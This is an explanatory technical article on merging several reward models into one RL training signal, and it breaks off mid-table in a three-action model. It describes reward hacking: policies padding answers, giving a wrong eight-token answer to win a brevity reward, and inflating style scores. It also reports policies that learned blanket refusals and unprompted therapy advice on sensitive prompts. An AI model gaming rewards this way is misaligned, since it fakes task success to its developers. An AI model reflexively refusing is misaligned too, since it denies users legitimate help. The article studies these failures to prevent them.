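# Combining several reward models into one training signal, and how policies exploit the easiest one

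## Why several scores must become one number

Developers usually finish training a large language model with reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to prompts, an evaluator scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more probable. One evaluator rarely covers everything the developers want. They may want answers that are correct, helpful, safe and reasonably short, so they score these qualities separately and combine the scores into one number with a formula. The choice of formula matters because some scores are much easier to raise than others. Almost any model can learn to write short answers, but hard mathematics takes skill. Under some formulas, training raises the brevity score while the mathematics score stagnates or falls.

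Researchers call the model being trained the *policy* because it assigns a probability to each possible response. A *reward head* is one evaluator's score for a response. It may come from a separate model, one output of a model that produces several scores, or a written rule such as a length limit. The *combination rule* turns these scores into the single number that training increases. The *primary head* measures what the designers want most, and the *easy head* is the one the policy can raise most easily without real improvement.

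### Learning a score from comparisons

A program can check a numerical answer or count words, but it can't check helpfulness in the same way, so developers train a second network, a reward model, to predict what people would prefer. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained ratings on an absolute scale, and asked them to pick the best of four responses instead. Even this was difficult, and on two of the tasks the researchers themselves agreed with each other about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

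Most reward models turn such choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Here $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, and $P$ is the predicted probability that a person prefers A. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize $-\log P$ for the choices people made, which penalizes confident wrong predictions far more than uncertain ones. For the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), labelers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 comparisons.

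Only the difference between two scores enters the formula. Adding ten points to every response's score would not change any prediction, so the zero of a learned head is arbitrary and developers set it by convention. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, while the InstructGPT team shifted theirs so that human-written demonstrations averaged 0. The choice of zero doesn't affect which response wins when there is only one head, but with two heads it can change the result of any rule that picks the lower score.

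### Raising the score, and how far to raise it

Once they have a reward model, the developers let the policy answer many prompts and make the better-scoring answers more probable. Unchecked, this pushes the policy toward text unlike anything the human judges saw, where the reward model's predictions have little behind them. The usual safeguard is a penalty on distance from the starting model:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

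The prompt is $x$, the response is $y$, $\pi$ is the current policy and $\pi_0$ is the policy at the start of training. If a response has become ten times as probable as it was at the start, the penalty subtracts $2.3\beta$ from the reward. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm equals the *KL divergence* between the two policies, which measures how far training has moved the model. Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to keep the policy in the range where the reward model is valid, to preserve some variety and, in their style-writing tasks, to keep the text coherent, a quality the human judges had not rated. Developers vary widely in how strongly they apply the penalty. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set the coefficient at 0.001 and suspected that they could have dropped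 the penalty.

The penalty addresses *overoptimization*, in which further gains in a reward score come with worse results on the true goal. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first systematic measurements of it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgment. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller "proxy" models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, then trained the policy against a proxy while tracking the gold score. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

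Two formulas fitted the curves, both in terms of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ responses and the proxy picks one, the gold score followed $d(\alpha - \beta d)$. For reinforcement learning, it followed $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$. (This $\beta$ is a fitted constant, not the penalty coefficient above.) The constant $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ sets how fast the proxy's errors reduce it, so the best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha / 2\beta$ and the reinforcement-learning curve peaks where $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, which moves the peak to a larger $d$ and a higher gold score.

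The KL penalty was of limited help against this decline. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it acted like early stopping. The policy stopped at a smaller distance from the initial policy, but at any given distance its gold score was no better than without the penalty. They warned that this result might be sensitive to their training settings.

More comparison data helps, though slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the set-up with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The achievable gain grew roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the allowed KL divergence. Because $M$ enters only through its logarithm, a tenfold larger dataset extends the useful distance by at most about 2.3 units of KL in the paper's theoretical model. The paper describes a fixed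 limit on KL divergence as the field's consensus recipe. All of this concerns a single score. With several heads, each can have its own turning point, or *proxy point*, and a policy may pass one long before another.

### Why developers split the reward

Helpfulness and harmlessness are the standard pair of qualities. Bai and colleagues collected separate comparisons for each, asking annotators to choose the more helpful response in one set of conversations and the more harmful response in another. A reward model trained mainly on one dataset did much worse than chance on the other. Training one model on both datasets largely solved that problem. A developer could use that model's single score without a rule for combining scores, but the proportions of the data would then implicitly set the trade-off between the two qualities.

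The trade-off can also be hidden in the instructions to labelers. The InstructGPT team asked its labelers to put helpfulness first in the training comparisons but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because those were what the team said it really cared about. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai, Pan and colleagues tried to spare labelers the trade-off. One of their examples is a question about how to become a serial killer. A complete, well-organized answer wins on helpfulness and a refusal wins on harmlessness, so a labeler who must name one overall winner has to settle the conflict alone. Dai and colleagues instead asked labelers to rank helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and trained a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) supports the worry about merged training. It compares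 helpful, harmless and mixed reward models and finds that optimizing both goals jointly creates tension inside the reward model itself.

Other heads are separate from the start because different tools produce them. A checker verifies a mathematical answer, unit tests run a program, a timer measures its speed, and a counter measures length.

### Why the policy needs one signal

A training step makes each sampled response more or less probable. The sign of the training signal sets the direction of the change, and its size sets the strength. A response cannot become both more and less probable, so if the correctness head scores it high and the brevity head scores it low, the conflict must be resolved before the update. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) proposes combining policies instead of rewards, arguing that merged rewards let conflicting preferences interfere with one another, though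 someone must still decide how to mix the policies.

Many of the experiments on this subject use Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Older methods trained an extra network to estimate how good a response to expect. GRPO instead samples a group of responses to one prompt and grades each against the others. The result is the response's *advantage*, which sets how strongly training reinforces it:

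$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

$R_i$ is the combined score of response $i$, and $G$ is the size of the group. The standard deviation divides by $G$, as in *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026). Suppose a policy generates four answers to a mathematics problem. One head gives 1 for a correct answer, and another gives 1 for a short one.

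| Response | Correctness | Brevity | Advantage from correctness alone | Sum of both heads | Advantage from the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: right, long | 1 | 0 | +1.73 | 1 | +0.58 |
| B: wrong, short | 0 | 1 | −0.58 | 1 | +0.58 |
| C: wrong, short | 0 | 1 | −0.58 | 1 | +0.58 |
| D: wrong, long | 0 | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1.73 |

With correctness alone, the mean is 0.25, the standard deviation is 0.43, and training reinforces only response A. After the developers add brevity, the mean rises to 0.75 and the standard deviation stays at 0.43. Training now reinforces B and C, which are both wrong, as much as A.

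Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts that the policy almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. Under a correctness head alone, one correct answer in a group of 64, the group size in *DeepSeekMath*, would get an advantage of 7.9, compared with 1.73 in the group of four above. The division also removes the size of the gap between scores. In a group of two, combined scores of 0 and 1 produce the same advantages as scores of 0 and 2, so a response that satisfies two heads gains no more than a response that satisfies one. *GDPO* (2026) raises this objection to adding up all the rewards and applying GRPO to the total, which it describes as the general approach.

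### Four combination rules

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) describes how to combine rewards as an engineering choice that teams currently tune for each project. Four families of rules cover most of the options. Let $r_1, \dots, r_K$ be the reward heads, with $r_1$ the primary one.

A *weighted sum* multiplies each head by a fixed weight and adds the results:

$$R = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k r_k$$

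A *minimum rule* uses only the lowest score:

$$R = \min_k r_k$$

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) also takes the minimum score, but for a different purpose. Its reward models all score the same quality and are trained on the same data from different random starts. The lowest score is a cautious estimate of that quality, provided the models do not share their errors. When the scores measure different qualities, the minimum picks out whichever quality scores worst.

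A *lexicographic rule* ranks the heads, like the letters of words in a dictionary. With two heads, response $y$ beats $y'$ under this condition:

$$r_1(y) > r_1(y') \quad \text{or} \quad \big[\, r_1(y) = r_1(y') \ \text{and} \ r_2(y) > r_2(y') \,\big]$$

This gives an order but not yet a number. Learned scores almost never tie exactly, so a practical version needs a threshold at which the higher-priority head counts as satisfied. A *gate* is a condition that withholds credit for $r_2$ until $r_1$ reaches its threshold.

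A *constrained rule* maximizes one head while it holds another at or above a threshold $\tau$, on average over the policy's responses:

$$\max_{\pi} \ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_1] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_2] \ge \tau$$

Other versions set an upper limit or an exact target. For such problems, developers commonly train on the signal $r_1 + \lambda r_2$, where the *Lagrange multiplier* $\lambda$ is a weight that grows while the policy violates the constraint and shrinks, never below zero, while the policy satisfies it. Dai and colleagues used this method to maximize helpfulness under a limit on harm. They limited the average harm because reinforcement learning offers no easy way to guarantee that every response stays within the limit. They also needed a meaningful zero, which an ordinary Bradley–Terry score lacks, so they added a term to the cost model's training that pushes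 harmful responses above zero and harmless ones below it.

### Two ways to exploit an easy head

A policy exploits the easiest head when training raises the combined score mainly through that head while the primary head's score stagnates or falls. This requires no intention, because training reinforces whatever scores above the rest of the group, and easy points appear in more samples. It can happen for two different reasons.

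Sometimes the head is wrong about the quality it is supposed to measure. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is always better, and a policy can then earn reward by padding its answers. They had seen policies write very long answers where people would have preferred a short one. Written rules fail in a similar way. Automated rewards have to take little compute, so, as *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, they tend to check for keywords, format or a matching answer string, and policies can satisfy them with templates stuffed with the right words.

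In other cases the head is accurate but easy to satisfy. Li and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on mathematics problems with a correctness head and a brevity head that rewarded any response under 200 tokens (word fragments). One problem was to find the remainder when $46^{925}$ is divided by 21, which is 4. A version of the model trained on correctness alone worked through the problem in 205 tokens and got it right. The version trained on the sum of the two heads wrote only the wrong answer, 1, in eight tokens. The brevity head scored this response correctly, because it was short. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same pattern over a whole training run, in which the combined score climbed while answer accuracy dropped, because the format and length rewards had saturated.

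Better data or a larger reward model can correct a head that scores quality inaccurately, but neither would have changed the result for the eight-token answer. To fix that case, the developers have to change either the combination rule or what the head rewards.

Early in their project, Bai and colleagues found that many policies gave the same exaggerated reply to any remotely sensitive question, for instance recommending therapy to users who expressed the slightest displeasure. These policies were trained on one merged reward model, but the researchers could separate its scores by type of prompt. On prompts meant to provoke harm, the scores had reached the upper tail of those in the comparison data, where a reward model is least reliable. On ordinary requests for help, the scores still had room to rise. The researchers thought this happened mostly because a policy can do very well on harmful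 prompts by learning to recognize and decline them, which takes far less skill than being helpful. They doubted that more harmlessness data would fix the problem, because if a flat refusal counts as the least harmful response, it is easy to learn and hard to improve on.

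## What each rule rewards, worked through on one example

Even a perfect training algorithm will produce the wrong behavior if the combination rule gives the wrong response the higher score. Suppose two reward heads, correctness (the primary head) and style, score two responses to the same prompt. The sound response, which the developers want, scores 0.7 on correctness and 0.6 on style. The gamed response scores 0.2 on correctness, but its headings, confident tone and tidy formatting earn it 1.4 on style.

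Neither response beats the other on both heads, so both are *Pareto-optimal*, meaning no available alternative is better on one head without being worse on another. Most of the theory in this area comes from multi-objective reinforcement learning, where every objective is legitimate to trade off and reaching the *Pareto front*, the set of all Pareto-optimal options, counts as success. Li and colleagues argue that this standard is too weak for reward hacking. They judge a policy by a true reward that cannot be observed during training. They define *multi-reward hacking* as occurring when every policy that maximizes the combined score does worse on the true reward than some policy with a lower combined score. If the true reward is correctness and these two responses are the only options, any rule that scores the gamed response higher causes multi-reward hacking.

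### Weighted sums

With weights of 0.5 on each head, the sound response scores 0.65 and the gamed response 0.80, so the gamed response wins. Raising the weight on correctness can reverse this. If correctness has weight $w$ and style has weight $1-w$, the sound response wins when

$$0.7w + 0.6(1-w) > 0.2w + 1.4(1-w)$$

This simplifies to $0.5w > 0.8(1-w)$, or $w > 0.615$. A weight of 0.7 is therefore enough when the gamed response scores 1.4 on style. If the policy raises that score to 3.0 with the same correctness, the required weight rises to 0.83. In general, when the gamed response leads by $s$ points on style, $w$ has to exceed $s/(s+0.5)$, which approaches 1 as $s$ grows. With a weight of 0.9, the sound response loses once the gamed response's style score passes 5.1, and with a weight of 0.99 it loses once that score passes 50.1. If the style score can grow without limit, any fixed weight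 below 1 eventually fails, and a weight of 1 ignores style altogether.

A fixed weight can be enough when the easy head's score has a maximum. Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, studied a small simulated world in which a network earns reward from its own task but must also respond when people need water. A fixed penalty for harmful actions can keep the network from choosing them if the value of its own task is bounded and the penalty is large enough, but no single penalty works for every possible value. In the running example, if style could never exceed 2.0, a weight of 0.75 on correctness would keep the sound response from losing to any rival with a correctness score of 0.2. A rival with 0.6 on correctness and 2.0 on style would still beat it until the weight passed 0.93. Whether that matters depends on how much correctness the developers are willing to give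 up.

Many written rules are bounded because they give a reward of either 0 or 1, but the primary reward may then be too hard to earn often. In the model that Li and colleagues analyze, a policy can pursue the primary reward and earn it with probability $\rho$, or pursue the auxiliary reward and earn it every time. If no response can earn both, the first strategy scores $\rho w_P$ on average and the second scores $w_A$, where $w_P$ and $w_A$ are the weights on the two rewards. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, pursuing the auxiliary reward scores higher on any prompt where the chance of a correct answer is below 11%. On hard prompts, GRPO's group standardization can further weaken the protection against policies favoring the easier reward.

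The weights also depend on the units. Doubling every style score has the same effect as doubling the weight on style, so 0.615 holds only for the scales in this example. Adding a constant to every score on one head doesn't affect the comparison, since both responses gain the same amount. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, note that weights suit objectives with comparable quantities, such as amounts of money, and that choosing them otherwise takes considerable knowledge of the problem.

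Finally, a sum doesn't show which rewards the points came from. A response with 0.1 on correctness and 1.2 on style averages 0.65, the same as the sound response. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* identifies this loss as one way that training settles on a shortcut even when each reward is valid.

### Trade-offs that a sum cannot reach

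A weighted sum can also fail to select a Pareto-optimal response at any weight, whether or not any scores are inflated. Suppose we add a compromise response that scores 0.4 on correctness and 0.9 on style. It is more correct than the gamed response and has better style than the sound one, so it is also Pareto-optimal, and some developers might prefer it to both. But it beats the sound response only when the correctness weight is below 0.5, and it beats the gamed response only when that weight is above 0.714, so it never wins. As developers raise the correctness weight from 0 to 1, the winner changes from the gamed response to the sound one at 0.615.

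Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues (2008), in *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts*, argued that this is a fundamental problem with scalarization, the practice of reducing several objectives to one number. They supported this with three test problems whose Pareto fronts were known. *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments* states more exactly that a weighted sum cannot find deterministic policies whose expected returns lie in concave regions of the front. On a graph with correctness on one axis and style on the other, all responses with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line. Maximizing the sum means sliding that line outward until it touches the last available point. The compromise response sits in a dent between the other two, so the last point the line touches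 is always one of those two.

A language model samples its responses, so its policy need not be deterministic. A policy that writes the sound response 40% of the time and the gamed response 60% of the time averages 0.4 on correctness and 1.08 on style. It matches the compromise response on correctness and beats it on style, so the compromise response is no longer Pareto-optimal once the developers allow mixtures and judge policies by their averages.

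Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, proved a general version of this. With finitely many states and actions, the average scores that randomized policies can reach form a convex set, which has no dents, so every point on the front is optimal for some choice of weights. Researchers had believed for more than a decade that the set could be irregularly shaped, which was the main reason for thinking weighted sums too weak.

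The result is of limited help in practice. In the example, a mixture is optimal only when the weight on correctness is exactly 8/13, or about 0.615. At that weight, all mixtures and both pure policies have the same weighted sum, so maximizing it doesn't favor the 40–60 split. Any change in the weight makes one of the pure policies the only optimum. Lu and colleagues found the same problem in general and fixed it by adding a strongly concave term to the reward, which directly rewards spreading out probability.

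The KL penalty used in language-model training is a term of this kind. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) gives the formula for the best policy under such a penalty. It multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{R/\beta}$, where $R$ is the combined score and $\beta$ is the penalty coefficient, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write the sound and the gamed response, and $\beta$ is 0.1. With equal weights, the best policy writes the gamed response 82% of the time. With a weight of 0.7 on correctness, it writes the sound response 75% of the time. The penalty makes the policy shift gradually between the responses as the weights change, rather than suddenly, but the response with the higher combined score still gets most of the probability.

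Under the 40–60 mixture, no user gets a response with the average scores, and six in ten get the gamed response. The convexity theorem therefore doesn't help developers who want every user to receive something like the compromise response.

### The minimum depends on where zero is

Under a minimum rule, the sound response scores 0.6, its style score, and the gamed response scores 0.2, its correctness score. The sound response wins, and raising the gamed response's style score any further would not change that, because correctness would still be its lower score.

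This protection depends on how the heads are calibrated. If 1 is added to every correctness score, the sound response has scores of 1.7 and 0.6, and the gamed response has 1.2 and 1.4. The minimums are now 0.6 and 1.2, so the gamed response wins. Adding any constant larger than 0.4 has the same effect, as does multiplying every correctness score by more than 3. Adding a constant doesn't change how any weighted sum ranks the responses. The zero of a Bradley–Terry score is arbitrary, so comparison data can't be used to determine which constant is right.

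Developers therefore have to decide what counts as an equally good score on each head. One option is to set the average score of human-written demonstrations to zero, as the InstructGPT team did with its single reward model. If the demonstrations averaged 0.9 on correctness and 0.5 on style, the lowest scores after the shift would be −0.2 for the sound response and −0.7 for the gamed one, so the sound response would win. If they averaged 0.1 and 0.9, the lowest scores would be −0.3 and 0.1, and the gamed response would win. The winner thus depends on which demonstrations the developers collected. A zero with a fixed meaning, such as the boundary between harmful and harmless in the cost model of Dai and colleagues, is a firmer basis for comparison.

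Even with good calibration, the minimum depends only on the lowest head. The sound response scores 0.6 on style and 0.7 on correctness, so raising its correctness to 0.9 would leave its reward at 0.6, and only better style would increase it. If each head gives 0 or 1, the minimum becomes a logical AND, which rewards only responses that satisfy every head. In the earlier group of four answers to a mathematics problem, none was both correct and short, so all four have a minimum of 0 and the policy would learn nothing from the correct one. Summing the log-sigmoids of the scores is a softer alternative that emphasizes weak heads but still counts the others.

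A related rule, Chebyshev scalarization, can reach the compromise response that no weighted sum selects. It sets an ideal score for each head, multiplies each shortfall from the ideal by a weight, and picks the response whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. Take the best available score on each head, 0.7 and 1.4, as the ideal, with weights of 0.6 on correctness and 0.4 on style:

| Response | Weighted shortfall on correctness | Weighted shortfall on style | Larger of the two |
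|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Gamed | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Compromise | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The compromise response wins. Tercan and Prabhu say the method can capture every Pareto-optimal solution but is hard to use for expressing a preference. In this example, the ideal style score can also be manipulated. If a response scores 3.0 on style and the developers update the ideal to match, the sound response's shortfall on style triples. Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, compared methods on problems with discrete actions and observations and concluded that scalarization functions often approximate the Pareto front poorly.

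Training can also apply a minimum in two ways when a policy writes many different responses. It can take the lowest head score for each response and average the results, which researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning call *expected scalarized returns*. Or it can average each head's scores over all the responses and take the lower average, which they call *scalarized expected returns*. The two methods can give different results for a minimum, but they always give the same result for a weighted sum.

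If the policy writes the sound response with probability $p$ and the gamed one otherwise, the average of the minimums is

$$0.6p + 0.2(1-p)$$

which is highest when the policy always writes the sound response. The minimum of the averages is

$$\min(0.2 + 0.5p,\; 1.4 - 0.8p)$$

which is highest at $p = 0.923$, where both averages equal 0.66. A policy that maximizes the minimum of the averages therefore writes the gamed response about once in thirteen times, because its surplus of style makes up for the sound response's lower style score. Scoring each response separately, as GRPO normally does with a combined reward, removes that incentive.

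### Priority orders

A lexicographic rule that ranks correctness first picks the sound response, 0.7 to 0.2, without using the style scores. Inflating the style score therefore can't change the result, and neither can adding a constant to all of a head's scores or stretching its scale. This protection depends entirely on which head is ranked first. If style is first, the gamed response wins 1.4 to 0.6 and correctness is never used.

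Under a strict order, a response scoring 0.701 on correctness would beat one scoring 0.700 whatever their style, even if the difference were noise in the reward model. *Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning* (Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári, 1998) considers problems where several solutions are optimal on the first criterion and a second can choose among them. It creates these ties by capping the first criterion at a threshold.

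Gábor and colleagues illustrated the idea with a hungry donkey standing between two plates of food. If it walks to one plate, someone may steal the food from the other, so a donkey that cares only about preventing theft stays where it is and starves. They proposed counting food only up to the amount the donkey needs to survive. All the policies that keep it alive then tie on food, the first criterion, and the rule picks the one with the fewest thefts.

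They also proved that optimal policies exist for a class of problems that includes lexicographic ones, and tested a learning algorithm on tic-tac-toe. The algorithm's first criterion was to win or at least draw, and its second was to finish quickly. Against all but the perfect opponent, it won in about 3.3 moves, compared with 4.2 for an algorithm that learned from the first criterion alone. It also lost fewer games, but probably because the second criterion made untried moves look attractive, which encouraged exploration. When the researchers gave the simpler algorithm its own exploration strategy, its results were comparable.

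For two heads and a threshold $\tau$ on the first, response $u$ beats response $v$ in either of these cases:

$$\min(u_1,\tau) > \min(v_1,\tau)$$

$$\min(u_1,\tau) = \min(v_1,\tau) \ \text{ and } \ u_2 > v_2$$

With correctness first and a threshold of 0.5, the sound response counts as 0.5 and the gamed one as 0.2, so the sound response wins. With a threshold of 0.1, both count as 0.1, style breaks the tie, and the gamed response wins. Correctness above the threshold doesn't count, so at a threshold of 0.5, a response with 0.5 on correctness and 3.0 on style beats the sound response. A threshold can also correct for putting style first. With a style threshold of 0.6, both responses tie on style, and the sound one wins on correctness.

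Tercan and Prabhu distinguish thresholds from *slacks*, which are relative to the best achievable result. For a traveler, a threshold might be arriving within 30 minutes, while a slack might allow a trip up to 20% slower than the fastest possible. Slacks suit developers who don't know what correctness score is attainable, but they have to find the best score before they can apply the slack.

A lexicographic policy is harder to learn than to state, at least for tasks with many steps. Standard Q-learning estimates the value of an action from the value of the best continuation. Tercan and Prabhu explain that the Bellman equation, which justifies this estimate, does not hold for thresholded orders, so thresholded Q-learning is not guaranteed to converge. They also found new kinds of ordinary problems on which it fails. This difficulty matters less for a language model that receives one score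 for a whole response, because the response can then be treated as a single decision.

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) gives guarantees for strict priority orders. The method starts with all policies, keeps those that do best on the first reward, keeps the best of these on the second, and continues down the list. A tolerance $\epsilon_i$ sets how far below the best a policy may fall at each step. The paper's first family of algorithms applies the same filter to actions. It estimates each action's value under each reward, discards actions that fall too far short on the first reward, then repeats this for the second.

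They proved that this method converges to a lexicographically optimal policy if there are finitely many states and actions, the rewards are bounded, the process ends or future rewards are discounted, the learning rates shrink at a suitable pace, and the agent keeps trying every action in every state. The tolerance must also be smaller than the smallest difference between any two actions' true values, which usually can't be known in advance. Without that last condition, the guarantee is weaker: performance on each of the first two rewards eventually falls short of the lexicographic optimum by at most $\tau/(1-\gamma)$, where $\tau$ is the tolerance and $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

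The second family works with policy-gradient methods, which include the algorithms used to train language models. It optimizes the first reward, then optimizes the second more slowly under a constraint that the first must not drop, and so on. Each update is a weighted sum of the objectives, with coefficients that change during training. The method has whatever convergence guarantee the underlying algorithm has for a single reward.

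In one experiment, an agent at a simulated intersection with heavy traffic had to avoid collisions first and reach its destination second. Avoiding collisions proved too difficult, and every algorithm crashed about as often as an agent acting at random, but the algorithms still learned to earn more of the second reward. Skalse and colleagues call this failing gracefully, which is reasonable if some progress is better than none. It becomes a weakness if the first reward is correctness on problems beyond the policy's ability and the second is style. The first head then can't separate the responses, so training depends only on the second, and the policy learns the exploitation that developers want to prevent.

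A gate withholds the second reward in such cases, but if the gate works by multiplying the two scores, a high enough style score can still outweigh low correctness. The sound response leads at first, with a product of 0.42 against 0.28 for the gamed one, but the gamed response's product is larger once its style score passes 2.1. Balogh proved the same of multiplicative gates in the simulated water world, where the harmful action wins above a computable level of reward. A veto has no such level because it removes unacceptable actions from the choice. If no action is acceptable, Balogh's veto allows only the least bad ones, so the other reward can break ties among those but cannot outweigh the harm.

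### Floors, ceilings and exact targets

A constrained rule can limit a head from below, from above or on both sides, and the effects differ. Suppose first that the developers maximize correctness and put the constraint on style:

| Constraint on style | Sound response (0.6) | Gamed response (1.4) | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor: at least 0.6 | allowed | allowed | sound |
| Floor: at least 1.0 | excluded | allowed | gamed |
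| Ceiling: at most 0.6 | allowed | excluded | sound |
| Equality: exactly 0.6 | allowed | excluded | sound |

The floor of 0.6 works because style above 0.6 adds no reward, so correctness determines which response is chosen. A floor of 1.0 is higher than the sound response's style score, so the gamed response is chosen instead. A ceiling on style rules out the gamed response and would also rule out versions with more inflated style. Equality does the same, but it would also reject a response that scores 0.9 on correctness and 0.5 on style, which the ceiling would accept.

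A ceiling matters most when style still earns credit. With equal weights and no limit, the gamed response beats the sound one by 0.80 to 0.65. If the developers cap the style score at 0.6, the gamed response's scores become 0.2 and 0.6, which average 0.40, so the sound response wins. Any cap below 1.1 would be enough here. Under a cap, further inflation earns nothing, while a ceiling imposed as a constraint penalizes it, so the constraint also discourages a policy from drifting upward by accident.

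*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) uses constraints to keep the policy from pushing each reward model past its proxy point, beyond which that reward model is no longer useful. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a version with one learned reward model, in which the policy stays as close as possible to the starting model while its reward hits a target. An exact target makes sense if a reward model is trustworthy only up to that target, but it makes less sense for a head that remains accurate, such as a check of mathematical answers, because there is no reason to stop the policy from improving.

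Developers could instead set a floor on the primary head, for example by maximizing style while requiring an average correctness of at least 0.5. If every response had to meet the floor, the policy could write only the sound response. Because the floor applies to the average, the best policy writes the sound response 60% of the time and the gamed one, which is mostly wrong, 40% of the time. Its average correctness is exactly 0.5, and its average style is 0.92. A limit on average harm can likewise hide rare but serious failures. Some methods, including one of the algorithms that Skalse and colleagues used for comparison, instead limit the probability that harm exceeds a given level. This controls how often bad responses occur but doesn't rule them out.

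The same example shows how constrained rules relate to weighted sums. The training signal is style plus $\lambda$ times correctness, where $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier. For a mixture to be optimal, both responses must earn the same amount:

$$0.6 + 0.7\lambda = 1.4 + 0.2\lambda$$

This gives $\lambda = 1.6$, so correctness gets $1.6/2.6$, or 0.615, of the total weight. This is the value at which the weighted sum switched from one response to the other. The constrained optimum therefore maximizes a weighted sum, but the developers choose the required correctness and the procedure finds the weight.

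The general reason is that when the reachable averages form a convex set, as Lu and colleagues proved they do for randomized policies, a straight line can touch the set at any point on its outer edge without cutting through it. The slope of that line gives the weights that make the point optimal. The argument also requires a technical condition, usually that at least one policy satisfies every constraint by some margin, which rules out cases that would need an infinite weight.

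The constraint works better than a fixed weight when the style score inflates. With a fixed correctness weight of 0.7, raising the gamed response's style score from 1.4 to 3.0 makes it outscore the sound response. Under the constraint, the same increase raises the required multiplier from 1.6 to 4.8, which raises the share of weight on correctness from 0.615 to 0.83. The best policy still writes the gamed response 40% of the time, because inflated style doesn't raise average correctness. The constraint thus stops inflation from making correctness worse, but it doesn't remove the gamed responses that the average-correctness requirement already permits.

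Convexity can fail in practice. If the policy must give a single fixed response and the developers maximize style with a floor of 0.3 on correctness, the right choice is the compromise response, which scores 0.4 and 0.9. No weighted sum selects it, so no multiplier can either. A multiplier that keeps adjusting will alternately favor the sound response and the gamed one. Randomized policies avoid this problem in principle, but training adjusts a neural network's parameters, and the score is not a concave function of them. Lu and Jiang note that Lagrangian methods can become unstable in such conditions.

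A constraint may also be impossible to meet. If the floor on correctness were 0.9, neither response would qualify, and the multiplier would keep growing. A lexicographic rule with a threshold of 0.9 would still choose the sound response, because 0.7 is closer to the threshold than 0.2. Tercan and Prabhu use this difference to turn a lexicographic problem into a series of constrained ones. They start with the most important constraint, add the others in order of priority, and stop when the constraints can't all be satisfied at once. Developers can set a floor directly if they know what level of correctness is attainable. Otherwise, they can use a priority order to push correctness as high as possible before style counts.

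## Why training drifts toward the easiest reward

During training, a policy repeatedly samples a few responses and reinforces the better ones. Under GRPO, this process can settle on a response that the rule scores lower than the alternative. Li and colleagues studied the process in what they call a two-channel model, where a channel is a reward head. The model is small enough for exact proofs.

### A model with three actions

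The model has one prompt and two reward heads, each of which gives 0 or 1. The primary head might check correctness and the easy head brevity. The policy chooses among three actions. The *null action* earns nothing. The *easy action*, such as a bare guess, always earns the easy reward. The *primary action*, such as working through the problem, is a real attempt at the task and can fail.

The prompt's compatibility $\eta$ is the chance that a response satisfies both heads, and it is the same for the easy and primary actions. The prompt's primary success rate $\rho$ is the chance that the primary action earns the primary reward when it doesn't satisfy both heads.

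| Action | Both heads | Primary only | Easy only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Easy | $\eta$ | 0 | $1-\eta$ | 0 |
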